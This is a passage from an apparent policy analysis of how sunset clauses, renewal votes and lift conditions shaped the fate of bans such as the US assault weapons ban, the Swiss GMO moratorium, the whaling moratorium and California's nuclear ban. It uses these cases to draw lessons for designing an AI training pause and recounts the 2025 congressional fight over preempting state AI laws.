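Opponents of the assault weapons ban had to pass a bill to end it during its first ten years. Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994, and in March 1996 the House voted 239 to 173 for repeal. The Senate never took up the bill, so the ban stayed in force. This fits Gersen's prediction that opponents will at first treat a ten-year law as permanent and try to repeal it.

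In 2004 the supporters had to pass a bill to keep the ban. On March 2 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend it for another ten years, according to Holland's *Senate Votes To Extend Assault Weapons Ban For Another Decade*. The split was almost the same in the earlier example of an AI pause, where 52 supporters could not overcome a filibuster to pass a renewal. The gun ban's supporters avoided a filibuster by offering the extension as an amendment, which needed only a simple majority. They attached it to a bill that would protect gun makers and dealers from lawsuits, a priority for the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' lobby.

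The NRA preferred losing the bill's lawsuit protections to accepting the ban, so it urged senators to vote no. They rejected the whole package 90 to 8, as CBS News reported in *Dems Win Shootout On Gun Bill*. The NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA (2004), said it would not let the bill become a vehicle for gun control and promised to tell the NRA's four million members how each senator had voted. Congress passed the lawsuit protections the following year without the ban.

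The drilling ban lasted so long because its opponents needed the funding bill that contained it. The NRA wanted protection from lawsuits but could wait a year for it, by which time the gun ban would have expired. Supporters of an AI pause would therefore have to attach a renewal to a bill that AI companies' allies in Congress needed before the pause expired. They would gain little by attaching it to a bill that the companies merely liked.

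The House held no vote on renewal. Supporters introduced a House bill in May 2003 to make the ban permanent, but Republican leaders controlled the floor and opposed it. A vote would have forced Republicans from moderate districts to choose between the NRA and voters who liked the ban. On September 8, five days before the ban expired, a senator who supported it complained in the Congressional Record (2004) that Senate leaders would not allow another vote and House leaders refused "to act at all."

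President George W. Bush had promised in his 2000 campaign to renew the ban. Mother Jones' *Shot Down* (2004) reported that he still supported renewal that March, but that the White House wanted the extension kept off the lawsuit bill. The senator who complained in September called the president's silence "deafening." This was a political attack in an election year, but Bush does seem to have done little to get a bill through a Congress his own party controlled.

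The statistical studies found that proposals do much better when the president supports them. Bush risked nothing by supporting the gun ban, because leaders of his party made sure that no renewal reached his desk. Four years later, he threatened to veto a funding bill in order to end the drilling ban. Supporters of a pause should care more about what the president would risk to renew it than about whether the president endorses renewal.

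The assault weapons ban would almost certainly have survived 2004 if Congress had needed to vote to end it. Its opponents had 47 senators and would have needed 60, and the president had promised to keep the ban.

### A weak case for renewal

The concessions that helped pass the ban also made it harder to defend. Senator Dianne Feinstein, its author, said in the Congressional Record that the law was meant to "dry up the supply" of assault weapons over time, without taking a gun from any lawful owner. A law that works this slowly may have little visible effect after ten years.

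Gun makers had also found ways around the ban. On the day of the Senate vote, the Violence Policy Center's *“Political Victory” Will Not Adequately Protect Police, Public* (2004) called the law "a ban in name only" because companies were selling almost identical versions of most of the banned guns. This criticism came from a group that campaigns for gun control.

If supporters of an AI pause won votes by accepting a narrow definition of the models it covers, the pause could be similarly weak when it reached its expiry date, and some of the people who had campaigned for it might think it wasn't worth saving.

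### Five Swiss renewals

The Swiss moratorium stops farmers from growing genetically modified plants commercially. It allows field trials and the sale of modified food and animal feed, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*. Voters approved the moratorium in November 2005 through a popular initiative, a proposal citizens can put to a national vote by collecting enough signatures.

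| Decision | Moratorium runs until | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Popular vote | 2010 | 5 years |
| First extension | 2013 | 3 years |
| Second extension | 2017 | 4 years |
| Third extension | 2021 | 4 years |
| Fourth extension | 2025 | 4 years |
| Fifth extension | 2030 | 5 years |

The government began work on the first extension in May 2008, more than two years before the moratorium was due to end. It sent parliament a bill in July 2009, as the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* describes. Campaigners had argued in 2005 that scientists needed more time to study these crops, and the government repeated this argument when it explained its proposal.

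Recent extensions have passed easily. The National Council, parliament's larger chamber, approved the fourth in 2021 by 144 votes to 27 with 19 abstentions, according to AgroPages' *National Council must report on coexistence and liability*. It approved the fifth in 2025 by 153 to 42 with one abstention, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. In the Council of States, the smaller chamber, nobody voted against the fifth extension and two members abstained.

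Members disagreed more about newer methods such as gene editing, which can change a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2021 the National Council refused to exempt them. The ETH Board's *Gene Technology Act* explains that parliament passed the fourth extension the following spring but told the government to propose a risk-based way to approve such plants. ISAAA's *Swiss Parliament Eases Restriction for Gene Editing* (2022) reports that the exemptions were for plants with added value for farmers, consumers or the environment.

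In 2025 the Council of States voted 27 to 14 to keep the newer methods under the moratorium, according to *Extension of the moratorium on genetic engineering*, published by the campaign site Wild beim Wild. None of the 14 later voted against the extension itself, so the final votes make the moratorium look less contested than it is. Its opponents have mostly stopped trying to end it and are trying to narrow it. Based on the bargaining models, AI companies would likely do the same if they couldn't get a pause lifted.

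The government announced in September 2024 that it would draft a separate law on new plant breeding techniques. It planned to send parliament a bill in early 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss GMO moratorium to be extended by two years* (2024). AgbioInvestor's *Swiss GMO Moratorium to be Extended* (2024) reported that opponents of looser rules responded with another popular initiative, also in September 2024. A parliamentary committee first wanted to extend the moratorium only until 2027. The government asked for 2030 to leave more time, and Swissinfo reported that both chambers agreed.

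According to the Lithuanian Ministry of Environment's *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques* (2026), the European Parliament adopted a looser EU regulation in June 2026. It treats some gene-edited plants much like conventional crops, if their genetic changes could also have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding. This change will probably strengthen the Swiss campaign for exemptions well before 2030.

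### Why one ban lapsed and the other survived

The clearest difference is who controlled the agenda. The Swiss government and parliamentary committees proposed extensions themselves, while opponents of the American ban ran the House and could let it expire by not scheduling a vote. Swiss bills also face no equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote threshold or the presidential veto. If parliament had let the moratorium lapse, its supporters could have collected signatures for another national vote, whereas supporters of the American ban had no way around Congress.

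The Swiss moratorium also had weaker opponents than the assault weapons ban. American gun owners had a national organization that could punish legislators at the next election. Syngenta, one of the world's largest seed companies, is based in Switzerland, but Swiss fields are a tiny part of the world market and the moratorium doesn't restrict research or sales abroad. Swiss farmers who saw little use for the available crops had little reason to fight for them. Environment minister Albert Rösti said in 2025 that conventional genetic engineering had not "delivered what was promised."

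Some producers gained from the moratorium because they could sell their food as free of genetic modification. In *Switzerland extends moratorium*, VLOG, a German trade association for such food, called the 2021 extension good news for its whole sector in Europe and complained of loud campaigning by the other side. The gun ban gave no comparable industry a reason to defend it.

The Swiss moratorium was also easy for parliament to renew. The first extension added a temporary clause to the Gene Technology Act, and later ones only had to change its end date. Renewing the moratorium let politicians put off the harder decision about what should replace it. The delay had little downside because few farmers were waiting to plant genetically modified crops.

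An AI pause would have opponents at least as determined as the gun ban's, and every extra year would cost them far more than the Swiss moratorium cost seed companies. Some businesses might support it, such as AI developers that had fallen behind, but they might want to race once they had caught up. Supporters can't choose who will run the House when the pause expires, but they might be able to include in the original law a way to bring renewal to a vote.

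Gersen describes an early proposal of this kind, a bill Senator Edward Kennedy introduced in 1979. Under the bill, the president would regularly send Congress recommendations on groups of agencies. If the responsible committees did nothing for a year, each chamber would have to consider the recommendations on the floor. A similar clause in 2004 might have forced the House to vote on the gun ban. For an AI pause, the clause would also need to limit debate in the Senate, or opponents could still filibuster. Even then the guarantee would be weak, because each chamber can change or waive its own procedures.

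### Gersen and Kysar on temporary laws

Legal scholars disagree about whether sunset clauses improve lawmaking. Gersen thinks they are especially useful for new risks. After a frightening event, people may overestimate the danger and demand a law immediately, and politicians find that pressure hard to resist. A temporary law lets them act, then decide again when they know more and voters are calmer.

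Gersen also expects sunset clauses to make lobbyists more honest, because a lobbyist who misleads legislators will need their help again at renewal. He compares this to venture capital, where investors pay a new company in stages and can stop if it disappoints them. By this reasoning, Congress should make an AI pause temporary, because the risk is new and uncertain and Congress would rely on companies for much of its information.

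In *Lasting Legislation* (2011), the legal scholar Rebecca Kysar argues for the opposite presumption, because Congress can always change an open-ended law when the facts change. Kysar's example is a travel ban on foreigners with HIV, which Congress wrote into law in 1993 and lifted in 2008 after scientists agreed that such travel posed little health risk. The example arguably supports Gersen's position more than Kysar's, because the correction took 15 years.

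Kysar's other objections are stronger. People can also underestimate new risks, especially when acting on them means giving up something they already have, and governments took decades to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes. If concern about AI faded faster than the danger did, voters and legislators would be too relaxed when the sunset required a second decision. Repeated meetings with lobbyists may also make legislators more loyal to the lobbyists rather than better informed.

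The best-known part of Kysar's case, which she first made in a 2006 article, is that temporary laws help legislators collect more campaign contributions. When a law is about to expire, the groups that benefit from it need legislators' help again. Legislators could also threaten to repeal a permanent law, but that threat is weaker because repeal takes a vote in both chambers. Contribution limits add to the incentive to pass temporary laws, since a legislator can collect more from several renewals than from one permanent law.

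Kysar quotes a member of Congress who, when asked why expiring tax breaks weren't permanent, replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" A lobbyist described telling clients that permanent renewal was a long shot, then getting them one more year and being rehired as a hero. When President Obama proposed making a tax credit for research permanent, Senate Republicans wrote to him asking for an extension instead. Viswanathan (2007), in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, also concludes that uncertainty about expiring tax laws lets legislators extract benefits from lobbyists.

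These stories don't show how much money legislators raise from sunset clauses. They also concern tax breaks, whose beneficiaries pay to have them renewed. Under an AI pause, the side with more money would want the law to expire. Legislators could still collect money from AI companies before each renewal vote, but the pause's supporters would have much less to offer.

Gersen and Kysar disagree less about a pause than about temporary laws in general. Kysar's presumption against sunsets is weaker for emergencies and experiments, and Gersen accepts that when a law comes up for renewal, Congress may ignore what it has learned. Both warn that people behave differently under a law they expect to end. During a two-year pause, AI companies would probably keep their researchers and computers ready to restart. Congress would learn what it costs them to wait that long, but it might learn little about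 the cost of a longer pause.

The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* finds that state sunset laws work best when legislators believe an agency or rule really will lapse unless they act. A credible threat of expiry is useful when the aim is to remove outdated rules, but the more credible it is for a pause, the more reason companies have to wait for the expiry date.

### How often Congress renews expiring laws

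Gersen wrote in 2007 that nobody had comprehensively studied what happens to temporary federal laws. In his examples, Congress renewed some and let others expire. In March 2006, about 18 months after it let the gun ban lapse, Congress renewed most of the expiring surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, the main law passed after the September 11 attacks. It also extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers, despite extensive evidence that it barely affected hiring. But it let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992.

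The best figures are for temporary tax breaks, which Congress usually renews in packages known as tax extenders. Kysar notes that fewer than two dozen tax provisions were due to expire in the early 1990s. By 2010, a congressional list of provisions due to expire through 2020 contained 251.

| Expired in | Number of tax provisions | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 52 | Renewed all of them in 2015, some permanently |
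| 2016 | 34 | Renewed nearly all in 2018 |
| 2021 | 40 | Renewed most of the energy provisions in 2022, but let many pandemic measures lapse |

*Expired and Expiring Temporary Tax Provisions (Including “Tax Extenders”)* (Sherlock 2022) reports that recent packages have generally included all or nearly all of the expiring provisions, often without systematic review. Congress extended the research credit 16 times in 33 years, according to Gleckman's *The Perpetual, Immortal, Eternal, Never-Ending Tax Extenders*. But Congress stopped renewing tax breaks for ethanol fuel after 2011, more than three decades after it introduced the first one. Government auditors had by then found that the tax breaks duplicated another policy. Congress also let much of its pandemic tax relief end after the emergency had passed.

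These renewal rates are a poor guide to the fate of an AI pause. Tax breaks have beneficiaries who will pay lobbyists to save them, while the cost is spread across all taxpayers. *Unintended Legislative Inertia* (Eyal-Cohen, 2021) describes a subsidy that began as a local fix for a temporary problem and grew until it was extremely hard to repeal. An AI pause would lack such beneficiaries unless some producers came to gain from it, as they did from the Swiss moratorium.

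Congress doesn't always pass the packages on time, either. Several business tax breaks lapsed at the end of 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Expired Tax Breaks Spur Corporate Push for Retroactive Fixes* (2026) reports that lobbyists immediately began trying to revive them. BDO's *Legislative Roundup* warned that 2026 would have few must-pass bills to which they could be attached. Congress has regularly let such provisions lapse for a year or more and then renewed them retroactively. A film studio loses little if its tax credit is restored retroactively, but renewing an AI pause late couldn't undo any training that companies had done in the gap.

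## Two bans that end only by decision: commercial whaling and new nuclear plants

The assault weapons ban expired without a vote, but opponents of a ban with no expiry date have to win a decision to end it. Countries in the International Whaling Commission (IWC) can lift the ban on commercial whaling, which took effect in 1986, only by a three-quarters majority. California's 1976 ban on new nuclear plants lasts until a state commission finds that there is a way to dispose of nuclear waste. Both bans are still in force, although some countries have continued whaling and other states have repealed their own nuclear bans.

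### The vote to stop whaling

The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits under a treaty signed in 1946. In 1972 a United Nations conference recommended a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling to let whale populations recover. The commission, which then had 14 members, preferred to keep setting limits for each species and population. Over the next decade many countries that did not hunt whales joined it, and some former whaling countries, including the United States, turned against the industry.

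On July 23, 1982, the commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1986 season. The measure needed three quarters of the votes, not counting abstentions, which was 24 of 32. It would have failed if two supporters had voted no.

The moratorium that the conference had recommended in 1972 would have expired automatically, but the one that passed had a review instead. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set the catch limits at zero for 1986 "and thereafter." They also commit the commission to assess the effects on whales and "consider modification of this provision" by 1990. Members could meet that commitment without changing the limits, which would stay at zero unless they agreed on new ones.

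A review clause like this might help an AI pause pass, because it assures hesitant legislators that somebody will look at the question again. Unlike a sunset clause, it leaves opponents of the pause with the burden of mobilizing to end it.

### Attempts to restore quotas

Japan has made most of the attempts to restart commercial whaling. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan Protests Whale-Hunting Moratorium* reported that in 1989 Japan asked for 320 whales for four coastal villages and the commission refused. Later proposals drew far more support but never came close to three quarters of the vote.

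| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Resume commercial whaling | 23 | 29 | 39 |
| 2006 | Let Japanese coastal communities catch some minke whales | 30 | 31 | 46 |
| 2018 | Resume commercial whaling and make quotas easier to pass | 27 | 41 | 51 |

Japan's side was 16 votes short in both 2005 and 2006. In 2006 it also won a 33 to 32 vote for a declaration that the moratorium was "no longer necessary." The declaration needed only a simple majority and had no effect on catch limits.

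That vote shows how much the ending rule mattered. If the moratorium that began in 1986 had been limited to ten years, it would have come up for renewal in 1996 and again in 2006. If renewal had required a three-quarters majority, as the original vote did, supporters would have needed 49 of the 65 votes cast in 2006. They had 32, which was enough to keep the actual moratorium in place but too few to renew a ten-year one.

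Congress couldn't give an AI pause this much protection through an ordinary law. It could require a three-quarters vote to end the pause, but a later Congress could repeal that requirement by the usual procedure. The Senate's 60-vote threshold is the nearest equivalent, and senators can change it. Countries that agreed to a pause by treaty could adopt a stricter voting rule, as the whaling countries did.

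### Recruiting new members

Any country can join the IWC, whether or not it has ever hunted whales, and each member has one vote, so both sides had a reason to recruit allies. Opponents of whaling benefited first. Thirty-seven members were present for the 1982 vote, while the whole commission had only 14 members ten years earlier.

Japan's camp later grew from a clear minority to a bare majority on some votes, as almost six countries a year joined between 2002 and 2008. Japan also proposed secret ballots, which the commission rejected 33 to 30 in 2006. Many observers thought the aim was to let countries that depended on Japan support it without criticism at home or abroad.

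The three-quarters rule made this recruitment a poor investment for Japan. Japan's opponents could block a change with just over a quarter of the votes, so one new opponent canceled out three new supporters. To outvote the 32 countries that opposed the 2006 declaration, Japan's side would have needed 96 votes. That was 63 more than it had and more than the commission's current membership of 89.

Recruitment was much more valuable in 1982 to the side that wanted the moratorium, which would not have reached a three-quarters majority without it. An AI treaty with one vote per country would create similar incentives. Countries with no frontier developers could supply the votes for a pause, but the countries that had such developers might then refuse to take part.

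### Objection, reservation and withdrawal

The whaling treaty lets a member exempt itself from a new rule by objecting to it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected to the moratorium. Norway kept its objection, hunted under scientific permits for a few years, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. The Environmental Investigation Agency, which campaigns against whaling, says Norway has killed about 17,000 minke whales since 1986. Before the moratorium it killed an average of 2,000 a year. Norway's whaling industry has shrunk since 2014 and regularly catches fewer whales than the government allows.

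Japan gave up its objection after the United States threatened to cut Japanese fishing quotas in American waters. By 1988 the United States had ended those quotas anyway, so it could no longer threaten to cut them. Japan then began hunting under the treaty's exception for scientific research. Most IWC members opposed this, and in 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan's research program in the Southern Ocean.

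In 2018 members rejected Japan's proposal and adopted a declaration committing the commission to protect whales permanently. That December Japan announced it would leave, and in July 2019 it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

Iceland left the commission in 1992 and later tried to return with a reservation, a statement that it did not accept the moratorium. In May 2002 the commission voted 25 to 20 to uphold an earlier decision not to readmit it on those terms, according to Just Food. Later that year members let it back in with the reservation. Treaty records published by the Dutch government show that Argentina, Mexico and the Netherlands formally objected.

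Between 1986 and August 2024, these three countries killed more than 44,000 whales, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2024). Whalers killed about 43,000 in 1931 alone. This comparison overstates the moratorium's effect, because whalers had already depleted many species by the 1980s and would have caught fewer anyway. But the moratorium seems to have had a large effect even on Norway, which never accepted it. Norway has caught fewer whales since 1986 than it used to catch in nine years, though some of that decline may reflect weak demand for whale meat.

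So the countries that couldn't win a vote kept whaling, but on a much smaller scale. An AI pause might be less effective. Japan's whalers now work only in Japan's waters, whereas a company that trained a frontier model in a country outside the pause could sell access to it worldwide. An AI company can't formally object to an American law, but it might move some of its work abroad if the law and export controls allowed it.

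A research exemption could be a bigger problem. Under the whaling treaty, each government issues its own scientific permits, so Japan decided for itself whether its hunt was research. Supporters of an AI pause will probably want to exempt safety research, and much of that research involves training and testing capable models. If companies could decide which training runs qualified, they could continue much of the training the pause was meant to stop.

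### California's condition for new nuclear plants

In 1976 California's legislature barred new nuclear plants until the California Energy Commission, which approves power plants, makes a finding about nuclear waste. The law exempted four reactors at two sites, Diablo Canyon and San Onofre. A companion law set a similar condition for reprocessing used fuel.

The current text, in Counsel Stack's *California § 25524.2*, sets out how the ban can end:

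1. The commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste permanently. A working disposal site doesn't have to exist yet.
2. The commission reports the finding to the legislature and waits 100 legislative days before approving any plant.
3. During that time, a majority of either chamber can reject the finding, and the commission must then reexamine it.
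4. If the commission reaches the same conclusion again, the legislature can stop it only by passing a law through both chambers within another 100 legislative days.

This is an agency release with an extra safeguard. The burden is on the nuclear industry until the commission makes its finding, and then it moves to the ban's supporters. At first they need a majority in only one chamber, which would protect them against a commission too eager to please the industry, but if the commission stands by its finding, they need a new law.

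Congress couldn't copy the one-chamber vote for an AI pause, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a law. Congress could still require a long wait between an agency's finding and the end of a pause. That would give the pause's supporters time to organize, although they would then face the usual obstacles to passing a bill.

### The 1983 Supreme Court ruling

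Two utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, challenged the ban in court. They argued that federal law already covered the subject, so California could not regulate it. A trial court agreed, but an appeals court did not. In *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to uphold the ban.

The Court held that the federal government has complete control over nuclear safety, while states decide economic questions such as whether they need a new plant and what kind to build. California said its ban was economic because, without a way to dispose of waste, nobody could predict what a plant would eventually cost, and the plant might have to shut down if waste piled up. The Court accepted this and also ruled that a 1982 federal law on nuclear waste had not taken the decision away from the states.

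California might have lost if it had justified the same ban on safety grounds. Any state that tried to pause frontier AI would have to consider how federal law limits the reasons it could give for doing so. The ruling also meant that the nuclear industry could end the ban only by satisfying its condition or persuading the legislature to change the law.

### Why the finding has never been made

Neither California nor a company that wants to build a reactor can satisfy the condition alone, because the federal government is responsible for permanent disposal. It was supposed to start accepting used fuel by 1998, and Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026) lists the program's problems, including legal challenges, licensing delays, poor management and rising costs. The federal Nuclear Regulatory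 Commission has never found that a demonstrated disposal technology exists, so the state commission has had no basis for its own finding.

Under an agency release, a regulator friendly to industry can end a ban too soon. California's regulator couldn't end the ban on new nuclear plants, however friendly it was, because the decision depended on the federal government, which had little reason to hurry for California's sake. In practice the ban has worked like one with a lift vote.

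An AI pause could get stuck in the same way if it lasted until scientists solved some open problem or foreign governments signed an agreement. If companies could end the pause through their own work, such as by passing a defined set of tests, they would at least have a reason to do that work, though they would also have a reason to lobby for easy tests.

Efforts to change California's law have made little progress. According to von Kaenel's *Q&A* (2026), the ban has been "a third rail of environmental politics for five decades." The California Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *AB 2647* (2026) notes that a 2024 bill merely to study small reactors stalled in committee. LegiScan's *CA AB305* (2025) shows that a 2025 bill to amend the ban died in January 2026 after a committee postponed its hearing.

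In February 2026 Assemblymember Lisa Calderon introduced a bill to let the state approve reactor designs that the federal government had licensed since 2005. Days before its first hearing in April, it became a bill to study new nuclear plants, according to the Davis Vanguard (2026). Assembly members therefore never had to vote on allowing new plants. Electric utilities and construction unions supported the study, while the Sierra Club and other environmental and health groups opposed it. The Assembly gave the bill final approval in August by 71 votes to 1, as GovBuddy's *Assembly Bill No. 2647* (2026) shows, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30.

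### States that repealed their bans

The U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024) counts 16 states that have restricted new nuclear plants since the 1970s. Some banned them outright, while others required voter approval, legislative approval, or a solution for nuclear waste. No state repealed its ban until 2016, and six have done so since.

| State | Ban began | Ban ended | Approximate years in force |
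|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 1983 | 2016 | 33 |
| Kentucky | 1984 | 2017 | 33 |
| Montana | 1978 | 2021 | 43 |
| West Virginia | 1996 | 2022 | 26 |
| Illinois | 1987 | 2023 for reactors up to 300 megawatts, 2025 for larger ones | 38 |
| New Jersey | 1970s | 2026 | 50 |

Excluding New Jersey, the department's 2024 list includes eight states with statewide bans: California, Hawaii, Maine, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Oregon, Rhode Island and Vermont. New York's ban covers only part of Long Island and nearby Queens, and Connecticut allows new reactors only at its existing plant.

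Several of these bans have conditions that would be harder to meet than California's. Oregon requires a federal waste site and a statewide vote, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*. Hawaii's constitution requires a two-thirds vote in each legislative chamber to approve a plant, the closest American parallel to the whaling commission's supermajority rule.

New Jersey ended its ban without solving the waste problem. State law had required a federally approved method of waste disposal. The new law lets the state's environment commissioner approve a plant if its waste storage is safe and meets federal rules, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Gov. Sherrill, PSEG CEO talk N.J. nuclear expansion* (2026). Plants already store their waste. When nobody can meet a condition, opponents of a ban may find it easier to persuade legislators to replace the condition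 than to formally repeal the ban.

### What drove repeal

The nuclear industry had wanted to end these bans for years. Electricity Forum's *Nuclear lobby goes 0-6 in overturning state bans* describes how all six of the industry's attempts around 2009 failed. One opponent of nuclear power predicted that 2010 would be even harder for the industry's lobbyists because the federal government had frozen work on Yucca Mountain. Wisconsin repealed its ban in 2016, although the waste problem was no closer to a solution.

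Legislators repealed the bans because they had come to want the electricity more. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that favors new reactors, attributes recent repeals to rising demand, goals for cutting carbon emissions and the need for clean power that doesn't depend on the weather. States also hoped to attract jobs, and some wanted to keep jobs around closing fossil fuel plants, according to the Energy Department.

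Data centers are part of the more recent pressure. Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026) cites AI's demand for electricity alongside the state's climate goals. Stanley Heller, an opponent, says in an article republished by Beyond Nuclear International as *Governors take a nuclear wrong turn* (2026) that New England's governors are promoting nuclear power to supply data centers. He disputes that the region needs it. But Wisconsin and Kentucky acted in 2016 and 2017, before the current AI boom, so data centers can't explain the whole trend.

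Political support has also broadened. Tomich (2026) reports in *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch* that officials in Democratic-led states are turning to nuclear power as demand grows and federal money for renewable energy dries up. Penn (2026) reports in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* that California lawmakers now worry much less about used fuel than about reaching 100 percent clean electricity by 2045.

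As with offshore drilling, an industry that had long wanted a ban lifted succeeded when energy became a pressing concern. An AI pause would probably be most at risk when something made voters or officials want more capable AI, such as a foreign rival's progress or a promising medical use. Lobbyists would be ready to use such a moment, though they might not be able to create one.

Construction did not immediately follow repeal. Kentucky went years without considering further nuclear legislation, then passed several laws between 2022 and 2024 to prepare for new plants, according to GAIN (2025), a federal program that supports nuclear development. New Jersey passed a law to buy at least 1,100 megawatts of new nuclear capacity only three months after lifting its ban, according to World Nuclear News' *New Jersey launches procurement process for new nuclear* (2026).

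### How well the bans held under pressure

The shortest of the six repealed bans lasted about 26 years, far longer than most supporters of an AI pause would ask for. But for much of that time hardly anyone was trying to build a reactor. The Energy Department describes two units finished recently in Georgia, a state without a ban, as the first new reactors built in the United States in more than 30 years. If companies weren't building reactors even where they were allowed, they had little reason to fight the bans.

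Once companies and governors became interested, the bans ended more often. Six of 16 ended between 2016 and 2026, or just under 5 percent of the remaining bans each year. That is slightly worse than the failure rate of the drilling ban, which needed yearly renewal, at just under 4 percent. Both figures are rough, and the second comes from a single ban, but they give reason to doubt that a ban without an expiry date is always much safer than one that needs renewing. A ban with a well-placed renewal clause can be as durable as one that ends only by a vote to lift it, if there is steady pressure to lift the latter.

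Two differences suggest that a federal AI pause that ends only by a vote to lift it would hold up better than the state nuclear bans have. State legislatures generally don't need 60 percent of a chamber to end debate, so repeal was easier than it would be in Congress. And 16 states decided separately, so some were bound to go against the bans as opinion shifted. But AI companies would want to resume work from the first day, whereas the nuclear industry's interest faded for decades.

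The whaling moratorium is better evidence of how much pressure a ban can withstand when only a vote can lift it. Japan fought the moratorium from the beginning, recruited allies and had a majority at one meeting, but the catch limits never changed because changing them required a three-quarters majority. American law can't reproduce that rule for a pause. Whaling was also a small industry by then, and few governments outside the whaling countries had anything to lose by keeping the ban.

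### When a ban outlives its reason

These bans lasted partly because nobody had to show that they were still needed. This helps when the danger remains but attention has faded, but it also keeps a ban in place after it has become a mistake. Critics fear that an AI pause would become permanent in the same way.

The whaling moratorium has moved furthest from its original purpose. Members adopted it when they were unsure how many whales were left, and promised to review it based on scientific advice. By 2018 the majority wanted to protect whales forever and let every population recover to the level it had before industrial whaling. A country that had accepted a temporary halt in 1982 could reasonably feel that the terms had changed. But members are entitled to change their minds, and the countries that wanted permanent protection won the 2018 vote openly.

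California's case is less clear than its critics suggest. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (2026), Calderon argues that the state made its choice "based on the technologies and needs of that era." Yet the reason written into the law still applies, because the country has no permanent place for its nuclear waste. Many legislators, however, no longer think the waste problem justifies giving up a source of clean power. Opponents of new reactors also have an economic argument. Penn quotes an environmental advocate who says solar, wind and batteries are now the cheapest and fastest option, and reports experts' warnings that new reactors would raise the state's already high electricity prices.

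The ban also made it harder to find out whether it was still a good idea. In 2021 California's energy agencies agreed that nuclear power counted as clean energy but left new plants out of their models of how to reach the 2045 goal, because the law prohibited them. Legislators therefore had no official estimate of what the ban was costing. The 2026 law explicitly lets agencies study nuclear power while the ban continues. If Congress paused AI until a regulator found that companies could control more capable models, it would have to allow enough research for the regulator to determine whether they could.

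## The AI industry's attempt to block state AI laws

In 2025, several of the largest AI companies wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI. They were challenging the status quo, because state laws stay in force unless Congress overrides them. They have lost every attempt in Congress so far. In the states, AI companies usually defended the status quo by trying to keep new rules from passing. They stopped the first major bill and helped to weaken two later ones.

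### A ten-year bar on state laws

When Congress preempts, or overrides, state laws, it normally replaces them with a national rule, as it did for trucking in 1994. The 2025 proposal would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years without setting a national rule, whether or not Congress later passed one.

Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces the idea of blocking state AI laws to policy analyst Adam Thierer. He proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024 for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that Google and Amazon partly fund. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plans in early 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all asked it to override state AI laws. OpenAI and Google also wanted a national framework, though OpenAI's would have been voluntary.

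House Republicans put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main tax and spending bill, with little public discussion. The House passed the bill in May 2025 by a single vote. Because the bill used budget reconciliation, senators couldn't filibuster it, but every clause had to affect the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband grants. A state that took any of this money and kept enforcing its AI laws could also lose its share of an existing $42.5 billion broadband program. Many insiders, including Vice President JD Vance, expected the Senate parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, to throw the clause out, but she let it stay.

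The industry then had the same advantage as supporters of the offshore drilling ban. The moratorium it wanted was already in a bill that the majority badly wanted to pass, so opponents had to win a vote to remove it. Even if every Democrat voted for removal, opponents needed four Republicans.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association supported the moratorium, according to *AI Regulation and Federalism* (Gundani, 2025). A lobbyist for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pushed for it, and American Edge, a group that Meta funds, said it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, also backed it.

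The unusual mix of opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general from both parties, more than 140 civil society groups and the advocacy arm of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Some Republicans disliked doing favors for large technology companies, while others cared mainly about states' power. Public Citizen, a consumer group, estimated that the moratorium would override more than 200 state laws, including laws against sexual deepfakes and AI phone scams.

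The industry was divided too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". Yet Anthropic belonged to TechNet, a trade association that had asked the administration for a moratorium on state laws about frontier models. A researcher adding up each side's resources would therefore have trouble deciding which side Anthropic's should count toward.

### Why the five-year compromise failed

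Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee held one of the deciding Republican votes. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices, and she wanted to keep it. At the end of June, Cruz offered her a compromise that cut the term from ten years to five. It also exempted state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness.

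The exemptions didn't cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and companies could have argued about those words in court for years. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, concluded that the exemptions would probably fail to protect the laws they named. Blackburn withdrew her support and said Congress should first pass its own protections for children and for privacy. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

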